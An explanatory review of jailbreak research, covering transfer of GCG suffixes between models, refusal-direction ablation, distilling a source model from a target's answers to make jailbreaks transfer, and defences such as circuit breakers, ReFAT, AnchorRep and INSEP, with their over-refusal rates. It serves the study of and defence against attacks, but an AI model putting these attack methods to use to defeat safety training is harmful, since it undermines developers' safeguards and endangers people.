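Ball and colleagues tested transfer between models only on Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, in both directions. Each direction had 9,900 pairs, which matches 100 suffixes tried on 99 requests each. They therefore seem to have changed the request as well as the model, and they used a hundredth of the data behind the results for a single model.

| Quantity | Llama 3.2 to Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 to Llama 3.2 |
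|---|---|---|
| Suffix push | 1.34 | −0.99 (not significant) |
| Refusal connectivity | −1.26 | −1.64 (not significant) |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.53 | 1.59 (not significant) |

When suffixes from Llama were used on Qwen, the pattern was similar to the one for Qwen's own suffixes. A larger push was associated with more success, and requests with a larger refusal component were harder to jailbreak. However, push was no longer much more strongly associated with success than the other quantities were.

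From Qwen to Llama, no quantity had a significant effect. Push may still matter in that direction, but hardly any suffixes worked, so the regression had little chance of detecting an effect. The baseline term β₀ was −23, which implies a chance of success of about one in ten billion for an average pair. An estimate that extreme mainly reflects how few successes there were in the data.

The researchers describe the difference as better transfer from a more strongly aligned model to a less aligned one. But Qwen is also easier to jailbreak with its own suffixes, so it may just be the easier target. Separating the two explanations would require testing suffixes from both Llama and Qwen on at least one other model.

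The definition leaves open whether the push is measured in the source model's activations or the target's. A large push in the target would help explain why a suffix worked there, but an attacker can't measure it on a closed model. To choose a promising suffix in advance, the attacker would need to know that a large push in the *source* predicts success on the target, which is a stronger claim and would need its own test.

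### Adding push to the search

A correlation between push and success doesn't show that push causes success. Ball and colleagues therefore changed GCG's objective to reward push directly. In schematic form, the new search minimises

*L*(*s*) = *L*_GCG(*s*) − λ·push(*s*)

where λ sets how much the push counts. The general idea is older. *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs* (2024) had proposed that moving a prompt's activation along an "acceptance direction" makes a jailbreak more likely to succeed, and had also tested the idea with a new optimisation objective.

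The experiment used Llama 3.2 and 20 requests, none of which the model answered without a suffix. For each setting of λ, the researchers optimised 100 suffixes per request and tried all 2,000 on all 20 requests. Plain GCG succeeded on 552 of the 40,000 suffix-request pairs, or 1.38%. The push term, at the best of six settings, raised this to 855, or 2.14%.

That is 55% more successes, but about 98 of every 100 attempts still failed. The four smaller settings of λ all beat plain GCG, so the gain probably doesn't come only from picking the best of six results. Its exact size is uncertain because the judge disagreed with the human reviewer on 1.35% of replies in the earlier check, which is about the same as the success rate here.

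The gain may also not be transfer at all, even between requests. Of the 40,000 pairs, 2,000 test a suffix on the request it was optimised for. The push term added 303 successes, which could all be among those 2,000 if the term mostly made suffixes better at their own requests. Separate success rates for a suffix's own request and for other requests would settle this.

With the two largest settings of λ, the success rate fell to about 1%, below that of plain GCG. This counts against the simplest causal account, in which more push always means more success. A search that concentrates on push does less to make the model begin an answer, and it may also push too far. Akar found something similar when adding an anti-refusal vector directly to Gemma-2-2B's activations. As the vector got stronger, the share of requests that got harmful answers rose from 23% to 50% and then fell to 41%, although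 with only 22 requests the fall amounts to two answers.

Ball and colleagues ran the same kind of test for orthogonal shift, with five suffixes per request instead of 100. Successes rose from 29 of 2,000 pairs to 53 with the smallest setting they tried, which worked best, and fell to 2 with the largest. A very small change to the objective can alter the course of GCG's search without noticeably increasing the shift, and a few lucky suffixes could account for the 24 extra successes. Since the regression results were also inconsistent, this is weak evidence that orthogonal shift helps.

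### Rephrasing the request

The second intervention changed the requests but not the suffixes. The researchers had Vicuna write ten rephrasings of each request, measured how much each one changed the refusal component, and compared this with the change in success. If refusal connectivity makes a request harder to jailbreak, rephrasings that raise it should lower success.

The refusal component correlated only weakly with success, at −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2. Squared, these correlations mean that it accounts for less than 1% of the variation in success on Qwen and about 3% on Llama.

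Even this small effect has another possible explanation. The instructions allowed Vicuna to put a request into a hypothetical scenario, which is itself a familiar jailbreak. A hypothetical framing might lower the refusal component and also make the model more willing to answer for some unrelated reason. Because the researchers changed the wording rather than the refusal component itself, this is closer to a second correlational study than to an experiment on refusal connectivity.

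### Whether moving away from refusal causes success

Ablation provides the best evidence that the refusal component has a causal role, because it changes the component directly. A suffix with a large push partly does the same thing, so it would be odd if push contributed nothing. The push also happens before the model writes its reply, so a successful reply can't have caused it.

But a suffix changes many things at once, and one of the other changes could cause both the push and the success. Attention is a good candidate, because Ben-Tov and colleagues found that universal suffixes take over the model's attention just before the reply. If the last template tokens receive little information about the harmful request, the refusal component should fall, and the model would also have less reason to refuse by any other route. Push would then be partly a side effect of the change in attention.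 Their evidence for attention is more direct, because blocking the attention to the suffix made nearly all the jailbreaks fail. The two explanations are compatible, and a regression on both measures could show whether push still predicts success after controlling for attention.

The refusal direction may also mix the decision to refuse with the recognition of harm, as Zhao and colleagues' results suggested. *HARC* (2026) reports that the two have separate directions in some layers, and that in Llama-3.1-8B these diverge most in the late layers. A suffix with a large push might stop the model from recognising the harm, or it might stop the model from refusing even when it still recognises the harm, and the study can't distinguish between these effects using its single measure.

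Push may matter less for other kinds of jailbreak. In Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's earlier comparison of jailbreak types, one role-play prompt succeeded on 97% of requests to a Qwen model even though it lowered the harmfulness signal less than many others did. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) found that the features that predict success are specific to each model and type of attack, and that a single direction captures them poorly. One direction may predict success so well in Ball and colleagues' newer study because that study covers only GCG suffixes.

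A larger push is not enough by itself. Akar's jailbreak suffixes matched their target activations about as closely as the German ones did, but worked far less often. The push term in the modified GCG search also helped only when the search kept enough weight on its usual goal of an affirmative opening.

There is even less causal evidence about transfer between models. Ball and colleagues tested their modified suffixes only on Llama 3.2, the model they had optimised them on. A direct test would optimise suffixes on one model with and without the push term, then try both sets on another model. IRIS comes close, but it also changed the target response, so we can't attribute all of its better transfer to suppressing refusal.

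## Similar representations predict which models share jailbreaks

The study of 10,000 suffixes per model tested transfer between only one pair of models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2026) compared 20 models to find out which ones share jailbreaks. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked reliably on the source model and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. The paper is the final version of a 2025 preprint that reported the same two factors for the same 20 models.

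### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

Angell and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2.5 families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters. They applied each of 33 jailbreak strategies to each of 313 harmful requests, all from the StrongREJECT benchmark, which gave 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, for about two million replies in total. Two of the strategies are previously published GCG suffixes, but most are role-play, persuasion, ciphers or odd formatting rules. The results therefore mainly concern prompts written by people or language models, not strings optimised token by token.

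GPT-4o-mini scored each reply from 0 to 1 with the StrongREJECT rubric. If *J*₁, …, *J*₁₀ are the scores of a model's ten replies to a prompt, then

- jailbreak strength: μ = (*J*₁ + … + *J*₁₀)/10
- jailbreak success: δ = the highest of the ten scores

A prompt that gets nine refusals and one answer scoring 0.8 has a strength of 0.08 and a success of 0.8. Angell and colleagues used strength on the source model and success on the target model to predict transfer. They counted a prompt as working on the target if its success was at least 0.5, so one answer scoring 0.5 in ten tries was enough.

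Replies to the same prompt varied so much that, for nearly one prompt in five, the best and worst of the ten replies were a full point apart. A test with a single reply could easily have missed the jailbreak. Even ten replies can be too few. In a talk about the paper, Angell (2026) described later tests with 10,000 replies per request, in which some plain harmful requests got a harmful answer about once in a thousand tries or less often.

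### Measuring similarity by neighbours

Angell and colleagues compared models by which prompts each one represents similarly, because models of different widths can't be compared number by number. This method comes from research on the Platonic representation hypothesis, the idea that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on similar representations of the world.

They ran each model on 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt, four-fifths of the way through the layers. For each instruction, they found the 100 others with the nearest activations. Let *G*_A be the set of all links from a prompt to one of its nearest neighbours in model A, and *G*_B the same for model B. The similarity of the two models is the number of links they share, divided by the number that appear in at least one of them:

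similarity = |*G*_A ∩ *G*_B| / |*G*_A ∪ *G*_B|

Here is an example with four prompts, two-dimensional activations and only one neighbour per prompt.

| Prompt | Activation in A | Nearest in A | Activation in B | Nearest in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | (1, 1) | Pizza recipe | (−2, 1) | Pizza recipe |
| Pizza recipe | (2, 1) | Bread recipe | (−2, 2) | Bread recipe |
| Poem about pizza | (5, 3) | Poem about the sea | (−2, 4) | Pizza recipe |
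| Poem about the sea | (6, 3) | Poem about pizza | (−2, 7) | Poem about pizza |

The models share three links. They differ on the poem about pizza, which is nearest to the other poem in model A and to the pizza recipe in model B. That makes five distinct links, so the similarity is 3/5, or 0.6.

Rotating all of a model's activations together changes their coordinates but not the distances between them, so every prompt keeps the same neighbours. For example, a quarter turn anticlockwise would move model A's activations to (−1, 1), (−1, 2), (−3, 5) and (−3, 6), and the rotated copy would have a similarity of 1 to the original.

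In the real measure, two unrelated models would share about one neighbour in 100 by chance, giving a similarity of about 0.005. A similarity of 0.28 means they share about 44 in 100, and 0.5 means about 67. Angell and colleagues rarely saw values above 0.5.

They used harmless prompts so that the measure would not simply reflect whether two models refuse the same requests. But they picked the layer that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship look a little stronger than it would at a layer chosen in advance.

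### The relationship runs mostly one way

Angell and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target. Among all pairs of prompts in which one worked on the target and the other didn't, AUROC is the share in which the prompt that worked was also stronger on the source. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. For each pair of models, they averaged the AUROCs for the two directions of transfer.

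No highly similar pair of models had a low AUROC, but some dissimilar pairs had a high one. High similarity was therefore a good sign that two models would share jailbreaks, while low similarity was weak evidence either way. In the talk, Angell called the overall correlation loose. It was much tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, and in three of those, both are Llama models with 70 billion parameters.

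Dissimilar models may share jailbreaks because some strategies work better than others against almost any model. If role-play breaks most models and ciphers break few, a jailbreak's strength on one model will predict its success on another even if the two models have little else in common. The final version of the paper reports that jailbreaks using a persona transfer far more often than ciphers. Angell and colleagues say this is because natural language draws on representations that models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of each model. But a cipher can also fail because the target can't decode it. In an example from Angell's talk, a model misread a request written without vowels and explained an ordinary tool for remote login.

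AUROC measures whether two models are vulnerable to the same prompts, not how vulnerable they are. If only ten of the 10,329 prompts worked on the target, AUROC would still be 1 as long as those ten were the strongest on the source.

Common origin could also explain part of the relationship. Models from the same family tended to have more similar representations, and they often share training data, probably including safety data. They might share jailbreaks because their developer left the same gaps in their safety training, while their similar representations are a side effect of the shared training.

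### Training the source model to resemble the target

Angell and colleagues therefore tried to raise similarity directly. They used distillation, training the source model for the jailbreaks (the student) on the answers of the target model (the teacher).

The teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on the answers. Fine-tuning on harmless data tends to weaken a model's refusals, so the researchers added 5,120 refusals that the student had written in response to harmful requests. Angell said in the talk that the student's safety training breaks down completely without them. The teacher received no harmful requests or jailbreaks during training. An attacker could use a closed model as the teacher, because the training requires only the teacher's text, but the experiment used only open models.

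| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Rise in similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen2.5 14B | 0.14 (from 0.28 to 0.42) |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | 0.10–0.12 |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | almost none |

The Gemma and Qwen models went from sharing about 44 neighbours in 100 to about 59. In all three cross-family pairs, similarity rose quickly, then levelled off well before training ended.

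Distillation within the Llama family had almost no effect on similarity. Angell and colleagues suggest that a student's capacity limits how closely it can match a teacher, and that small models in a family may already be near this limit because developers often distil them from larger ones or train them on the same data. The preprint does not report how distillation within the family affected transfer. An improvement in transfer without a rise in similarity would point to some other effect of distillation.

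For the three cross-family pairs, the researchers first retested the 10,329 existing prompts. They selected those whose strength on the student exceeded a threshold, then averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation in every pair and at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell described the gains as slightly marginal in the two smaller pairs and larger in the pair with the biggest models.

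Distillation changed only which prompts counted as strong on the student. The prompts did not become more effective against the teacher, since neither the prompts nor the teacher changed. Suppose two prompts are strong on the student but only the first works on the teacher, so their average success on the teacher is 0.5. If distillation makes the student resist the second prompt, that prompt is no longer counted and the average rises to 1, although the attacker has gained no new jailbreak. The distilled student is a better guide to which existing prompts will work on the teacher.

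A second test did produce new prompts. As in IRIS, the researchers ablated the student's refusal direction to get an answer to each of the 313 requests. They then used GCG to find a suffix that would make the unablated student give that answer. They did not use IRIS's penalty on the refusal direction.

Suffixes from the distilled students transferred to the teachers better than suffixes from the original students, in all three pairs and at every threshold. The gain was small for the smallest models. Angell put the relative gain at almost 50% for larger models, and higher still for the largest. These rates cover only suffixes that worked on the student, and many didn't, because GCG had a fixed budget. The rates therefore don't measure what share of the 313 requests an attacker could get answered.

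The apparent effect of size is based on three pairs, each trained once. The largest pair also had the largest rise in similarity and the only Gemma teacher, so any of these differences could explain its larger gain.

### What else distillation changes

Distillation can change how readily the student refuses. AIM, an old role-play prompt in which the model plays an amoral chatbot, had an average strength of almost 0.9 on Qwen2.5 7B but was much weaker on Llama-3.1 8B. After training on Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted AIM far better. Angell suggests that a student can inherit a teacher's resistance to jailbreaks as well as its weaknesses, and compares this to subliminal learning. In the best-known example, a model told to love owls generates lists of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers comes to favor owls too. König, Kazmi and colleagues write in *Quantifying Subliminal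 Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* that qualitative evidence supports the effect, but that its size had not been measured systematically.

A simpler explanation is that the thousands of refusals in the training data could have made Qwen more cautious, whichever model had supplied the harmless answers. The result on the first test could also improve without any new jailbreaks, because AIM prompts that no longer worked on the student would drop out of the average.

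Distillation can also make a student less safe. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, even though they trained students on a commercial model's refusals in order to prevent jailbreaks. GCG would probably find different suffixes on a student that refuses more readily or less readily, even if the student's similarity to the teacher stayed the same.

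The student also learns the teacher's writing style. In the second test, GCG targeted an answer written by the distilled student, and that answer probably resembled what the teacher would write. Yang and colleagues attributed poor transfer partly to openings that a model would not naturally produce, so a more natural opening could account for some of the gain. Using the same answers for the student before and after distillation would remove this difference.

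A second teacher would be another useful control. If a student trained on Gemma's answers also produced better suffixes against Llama, the extra training would be a better explanation than similarity to Gemma. At the talk, a listener asked whether the resistance to AIM came from the teacher or from further training in general, and Angell replied that there wasn't enough evidence to say.

The timing doesn't settle the question either, because transfer did not rise in step with similarity. Angell and colleagues think this is because they measured similarity at one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

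The abstract of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* on the conference page says that raising similarity through distillation "causally increases" transfer, while the version in an archive of the proceedings says "systematically increases". The experiment is good evidence that distillation improved transfer, but weaker evidence that similarity was the reason.

### Similar models that break on different jailbreaks

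Angell and colleagues conclude that jailbreaks transfer because models share representations, not because of isolated gaps in safety training. Another listener at the talk proposed a counterexample. A model would represent harmless prompts almost identically just before and just after refusal training, but it would answer harmful requests before the training and refuse them after. Angell replied that finding the correlation with harmless prompts makes the result stronger, because such prompts measure what matters for jailbreaks less directly. That is a fair defence of the correlation, but the counterexample still shows that similarity on harmless prompts isn't enough for two models to share jailbreaks. The study contained no such pair, because all 20 models had been through safety training.

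*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examines twelve models that differ only in the training run. They were vulnerable to different jailbreaks, yet their refusal directions largely corresponded. The study took a refusal direction from a model with a different base model, rotated it into the target's coordinates and ablated it. In eleven of the twelve targets, this raised compliance with harmful requests at least 80% as much as ablating the target's own direction did. In the other target, it raised compliance 43% as much. Models can therefore represent refusal in matching ways and still respond differently to a particular jailbreak.

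The two studies may be compatible, because they could be measuring different things. AUROC over 33 very different strategies can be high if role-play works well on both models and ciphers work poorly on both, even if many individual prompts work on only one of them. Angell thinks jailbreaks probably exploit several weaknesses, which would explain why researchers have not found a single mechanism.

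### Why similarity helps text but not inserted vectors

Similar representations may help jailbreaks transfer even though Gupta and colleagues' soft prompts hardly ever transferred between independently developed models. The neighbour measure ignores rotation, so it can rate two models as similar even when a vector inserted into one would have a different effect in the other.

The average activation for the poems minus the average for the recipes is (4, 2) in model A and (−2, 4) in the copy rotated by a quarter turn. Suppose adding "in verse" to a recipe request moves A's activation by (4, 2). The copy processes the same words with its own weights, so its activation moves by (−2, 4), the equivalent change in its coordinates. But if someone adds A's vector (4, 2) directly to the copy's activation, the activation moves at right angles to the copy's difference between recipes and poems, so it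 becomes no more like the activation for a poem.

The same reasoning applies to the two networks in Gupta and colleagues' proof. The target network in effect converts a change in the input into its own coordinates, but it does not convert a vector inserted directly.

The 2026 version of *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* attributes the advantage of text partly to its entering through a "shared, discrete tokenizer". That can't be quite right for models from different families, because Llama, Gemma and Qwen split text into different tokens. What they share is the text itself, whose meaning each has learnt from similar documents.

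This account requires models to have similar structure in different coordinates, and work on harmless concepts supports that. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports that language and vision models approximately match after a rotation. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), researchers fitted a linear map between the vectors that two models use to turn activations into tokens. They used such maps to transfer steering vectors from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to the 8-billion-parameter model. In most cases, the mapped vectors had effects similar to the originals. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), steering vectors mapped by a rotation scored within 5.6 points, on average, of the target model's own vectors for how faithfully they produced the intended concept.

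*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026) gives separate rules for converting steering vectors, which change an activation, and probes, which turn an activation into a score, from one model to another. Let *M* be the map fitted from model A to model B, and *N* the map fitted from B to A. A steering vector *v* from A becomes *Mv* in B, while a probe *w* becomes *N*ᵀ*w*. For a pure rotation between models of the same width, *N* is the transpose of *M*, so the two rules agree.

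Neighbour similarity ignores other changes besides rotation, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a simple map exists. In model A of the recipe example, moving the two poems as a pair much further from the recipes would leave every nearest neighbour unchanged, but no rotation could undo the move. Even when two real models have a similarity of 0.5, a third of each prompt's neighbours in one model aren't its neighbours in the other.

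Distilled students would be a good test of the explanation. They are trained on the teacher's text, which does not push their internal coordinates to match the teacher's. If the explanation is right, a soft prompt or refusal direction copied unchanged from a distilled student should still fail on the teacher, even though text jailbreaks from the same student transfer better. A map fitted between the two models should also work better after distillation than before.

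## Defences built on representation findings

If jailbreaks transfer between models partly because the models represent text in similar ways, a developer might protect a model by changing how it represents harmful requests. AnchorRep, a defence from September 2026, does this to stop jailbreaks developed on another model. Open models have a further weakness, because anyone who downloads the weights can remove the refusal direction. A defence against transferred jailbreaks may do nothing to prevent that, so developers need to test protection against each attack separately.

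### Circuit breakers and refusal-feature adversarial training

In 2024, a team that included three of GCG's inventors introduced circuit breakers, a training method that pushes a model's activations on harmful text away from their original values and keeps its activations on ordinary text where they were. If an attack gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the rest of the answer should then become incoherent, often gibberish. The developer doesn't have to anticipate the attack. Later attacks, including IRIS, still succeeded against models trained this way.

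Circuit breakers can also make a model answer harmless requests with gibberish. In *AnchorRep*, the researchers retrained circuit breakers on Llama 3 from the official recipe, and the model answered 77% of 1,320 harmless requests with gibberish. Those requests were written to look dangerous, and the original model already refused 66% of them, so everyday use would suffer much less. On MT-Bench, a set of ordinary two-turn conversations, the retrained model scored 0.18 points out of 10 below the original. The version that the inventors of circuit breakers released scored 0.77 points above the original, apparently because it often failed to stop and wrote extra turns, which raised its scores from the judging model. Comparisons that used the released version may therefore have understated how much circuit breakers reduce a model's usefulness.

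Refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT), which Yu and colleagues published in 2025, simulates the ablation attack during training. Every few steps, it computes a refusal direction for each layer. It removes those directions on a random half of the harmful examples while the model is trained to refuse, so the model has to learn another way to refuse. Yu and colleagues tested the result against both ablation and text attacks such as GCG. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* reports a later test on a small Llama model, in which ReFAT raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 7.8% to 23.8%.

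### AnchorRep and text from other models

AnchorRep trains the protected model to arrange harmful requests differently from a second model, the anchor, whose weights stay fixed. It measures the resemblance with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Gupta and colleagues also used to compare models. Let *K*₁ be a table of the dot products between the protected model's activations for every pair of prompts, after subtracting the average activation, and let *K*₂ be the same table for the anchor. Then

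CKA = ⟨*K*₁, *K*₂⟩ / (‖*K*₁‖ ‖*K*₂‖)

where the numerator multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. CKA is close to 1 if the two models treat the same prompts as alike, and it falls towards 0 as their arrangements diverge. The full training loss is

*L* = γ·CKA + α*L*_refuse + β*L*_stay + ε*L*_output + δ*L*_text

Lowering CKA specifies what the activations should move away from, but not where they should move. *L*_refuse provides a target by rewarding activations on harmful requests that point along the refusal direction. *L*_stay penalises movement from the original activations, most heavily on harmless prompts, and *L*_output keeps the model's next-token probabilities on harmless prompts close to the original ones. *L*_text trains on written refusals and is for models that refuse weakly to begin with. Training uses 30 harmful requests and no jailbreaks, and takes 15 to 30 minutes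 on one GPU.

The researchers protected five models from 2023 and 2024. They tested each with about 2,000 GCG suffixes from 20 source models and checked the apparent successes by hand. They also ran GCG directly on the protected weights. The table's last column shows the change in how often each model refused the 1,320 harmless but dangerous-looking requests.

| Model | Existing suffixes, before and after | New GCG search, before and after | Change in refusals |
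|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 1.5% → 0.4% | 2% → 2% | −7.7 points |
| Mistral-7B | 36.0% → 1.1% | 76% → 40% | +4.1 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 2.9% → 0.0% | 86% → 54% | +6.1 points |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 1.1% → 1.0% | 42% → 10% | +6.2 points |
| Phi-3-14B | 1.3% → 0.0% | 54% → 42% | −1.0 point |

(The paper's main results table gives 1.1% for the protected Llama 3 and 0.4% for Qwen.)

Nearly all the evidence that AnchorRep stops transfer comes from Mistral. The other four models resisted at least 97% of the suffixes without the defence, so they had little room to improve. On 500 attacks built from HarmBench requests, the success rate with AnchorRep fell from 11.8% to 2.0% on Mistral but rose from 5.4% to 6.4% on Qwen.

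AnchorRep did little damage to ordinary use on most measures. None of the five models produced gibberish on the harmless requests, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell by at most 1.5 points. But on another set of harmless requests, Vicuna's refusal rate rose from 23.6% to 36.4%. AnchorRep's main advantage over circuit breakers is that it does less damage to ordinary use. Circuit breakers also cut transfer to Mistral to 1.0%, but they turned 22% of its replies to the dangerous-looking requests into gibberish. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the researchers ran the older methods with published recipes but settled on AnchorRep's design after about 300 training runs.

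AnchorRep probably does not work for the reason its designers give. When they dropped the CKA term on Mistral and kept the rest of the loss, no transferred suffix succeeded, but over-refusal rose by 32 points, compared with 4 with the full loss. On requests with a GCG suffix attached, the similarity to the anchor was 0.36 without the CKA term and 0.35 with it. So the other terms can block the suffixes by themselves, and the CKA term seems mainly to keep the model usable.

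The evidence that motivated the design is also mixed. The correlation between CKA similarity and GCG transfer was 0.91 for models of the same family, but −0.34 for models of different families. The second result is the relevant one for an attacker who develops a suffix on an open Llama model and sends it to another company's model.

An attacker who can run a search on the protected model's weights succeeds far more often than one who reuses existing suffixes. On Mistral, new GCG suffixes succeeded 40% of the time and existing ones 1.1%. Attacks that optimise input vectors still worked on 88% of requests to Vicuna and 86% of requests to Qwen. TAP, in which a language model keeps rewriting the request, succeeded as often on the protected Mistral and Phi-3 as on the originals.

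These attacks target the protected model without exploiting how the defence works. The researchers acknowledge that they did not try a suffix search against the protected model and its anchor together. They also did not try activation-guided text such as IRIS, or a source model distilled from the protected model's answers, the method Angell and colleagues used to improve transfer. Distillation seems the most relevant missing test, because it needs only text from the protected model and could make the source model resemble it again.

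### Whether well-optimised suffixes overfit

*AnchorRep* reports evidence that long searches overfit a suffix to its original request, based on trying 15 GCG suffixes from five source models on 29 new requests each to the unprotected Mistral. Suffixes with a high final loss succeeded 71.3% of the time, compared with 46.3% for those with a low loss. The most successful suffix had a high loss of 2.04 and worked on 93.1% of the requests.

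However, there were only fifteen suffixes, from different models, so a high loss may partly indicate that the source model was hard to attack. A second experiment used only Mistral as the source model and suggested the opposite. Suffixes from ten-step searches had an average loss of 2.94 and worked on other requests 30% of the time. After 500 steps, the average loss was 1.06 and the success rate was 36%, or five more successes in 80 attempts.

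Together, the two experiments suggest that a suffix gains most of its general effect early and that further optimisation adds little, though they don't show that continuing reduces this effect. Even the early gain may be limited to weakly protected models, since suffixes worked on other requests less than 1% of the time on Llama 3 and Vicuna.

### Varying how a model refuses

Three studies from 2026 try to make an open model's refusal harder to remove. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* begins with the question of why refusal is so concentrated in the first place. Many refusals in safety datasets begin the same way, often with "I". When a model learns to predict the first token *r* of a refusal, the gradient for its last activation is

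*g* = −*w*ᵣ + *Wp*

where *w*ᵣ is the output vector for that token and *Wp* is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the model's current predictions. If every refusal starts with the same token, the same *w*ᵣ appears in every example, and training pushes the activations for all harmful requests in roughly the same direction.

The study measures variety by stable rank, roughly the number of directions that account for much of the variation. For the first tokens of a set of refusals, it equals 1/*f*, where *f* is the share of refusals that begin with the most common token. The stable rank is therefore 1 if all refusals begin with "I", and 16 if they are split equally among 16 first tokens.

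To test the idea, the study trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. The number of different opening tokens in the refusals varied between runs (1, 4, 8, 12 or 16), and each run stopped once the model refused at least 60% of the questions. When the openings were more varied, the activations for refused questions spread over more directions, and ablating a single direction removed fewer refusals.

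An attacker could respond by removing several directions, but the study does not test this, nor does it test fine-tuning or attacks on individual learned features. It used only one small model and an artificial kind of refusal, so its evidence is stronger for the explanation of why refusal is concentrated than for the defence.

### Matching the activations of harmful and harmless requests

Another approach is to train away the difference that the attacker measures. *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?* reports fine-tuning a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on the gap between its mean activations for harmful and harmless requests at every layer. The training also used distillation from the original model to preserve its answers. Without distillation, the penalty made the model refuse more harmless requests, and one version refused more than half of them.

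The attack removes one direction, computes a new one on the altered model, removes that too, and continues for up to 20 directions. It took 4 removals before the original model was clearly refusing fewer than 30% of harmful requests, 5 for the model with distillation alone, and 11 for the matched model, so the gain came from matching.

That attack followed a common rule and ignored the last fifth of the layers when looking for directions. Once the researchers let it use every layer, the matched model gave way after 3 removals, while the original held out for all 20. The attack's second and third directions came from layers that the first version had skipped. Matching had apparently moved the information about refusal to places where the standard attack doesn't look. (The original model's result is strange in its own right, because a wider choice of layers made the attack weaker. Picking the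 best direction at each step evidently doesn't always produce the best set.)

An attack that optimised its directions by gradient descent also erased the matched model's advantage. With one direction removed, the matched model still refused 68% of harmful requests, compared with 53% for the original, but with four removed it refused 22%, compared with 31%. ReFAT did better, refusing more than 30% of harmful requests at every number of directions tested, although it also refused about a fifth of harmless ones. On a small Qwen model, matching made refusal slightly easier to remove, taking one removal instead of two.

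The study doesn't cover fine-tuning, other kinds of weight editing, removing different directions at different layers, or jailbreak prompts. Each version of the model also came from a single training run, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

### INSEP

*INSEP* has a similar aim but a different measure and a much wider test. It projects activations onto the difference-in-means direction and computes

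*d* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂)² / (*v*₁ + *v*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the mean projections for harmful and harmless requests, and *v*₁ and *v*₂ are their variances. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the mean projections were 7.8 and 2.8. If both variances were 1, *d* would be 25/2 = 12.5. Bringing the means to within 1 of each other would reduce it to 0.5. Shrinking all the activations wouldn't help, because the numerator and denominator would shrink together. At each step the software picks the prompts that the model currently separates best and trains on those, so the model can't satisfy the objective on easy cases alone. Other terms in the loss preserve the model's refusals and its ordinary answers.

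The researchers tested INSEP and six other defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and repeated the training with different random seeds. The table shows average harm on Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale from 0 to 1. ACE is a version of ablation that adds a fixed offset, and Heretic is a tool that searches automatically for the best way to remove refusal. In the last attack, the attacker writes an affirmative opening for the model's reply.

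| Defence | One direction | ACE | Several directions | Heretic | Written opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| INSEP | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.91 | 0.10 |
| ReFAT | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.53 |

INSEP also had the highest combined score on all eight models. This score multiplies safety under attack by answer quality and retained exam performance. INSEP averaged 0.80, compared with 0.56 for circuit breakers and 0.47 for no defence. The combined score helps identify models that appear safe only because they have stopped working. For example, one rival defence reached a harm score of 0.003 on a small Llama model by refusing 86% of harmless requests.

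The older defences might do better with more careful tuning. In the table, circuit breakers score so close to the undefended model that the default training may hardly have changed Qwen. A search over 100 sets of training choices raised their combined score on Qwen from 0.46 to 0.76, still below INSEP's 0.86. INSEP also has an advantage on the last attack because it is the only defence trained against written openings, although the test used different openings from those in training.

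The biggest untested threat to INSEP is an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, as the paper acknowledges. The weight-editing attacks in the table start from averages or clusters of activations, which INSEP trains the model to make uninformative. Representation matching also looked effective against averages but failed against optimised directions. INSEP may hold up better, since it gave much stronger protection on far more models, but this hasn't been tested. The study also didn't test suffix optimisation, so it doesn't show whether INSEP helps against transferred text.

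Brief fine-tuning defeats INSEP and every other defence in the study. After 100 steps of training on harmful examples, the harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.72 with INSEP and 0.73 with no defence. The researchers treat fine-tuning as a separate threat and leave it out of their rankings, but an attacker with the weights can use it.

### Safeguards outside the model

Besides relying on the model's own refusals, a company that hosts a model can run an input classifier on each request and an output classifier on each reply, limit how often people can send requests, and close the accounts of those who misuse the service. An output classifier is a useful second barrier because it has its own weights and reads the finished answer. A suffix that suppresses the refusal direction in the chat model won't necessarily affect the classifier, and detailed harmful instructions usually still look harmful.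 If a jailbreak gets harmful answers on 20% of attempts and the classifier misses 45% of those answers, the attacker receives a harmful answer on 9% of attempts, provided the two failures are independent.

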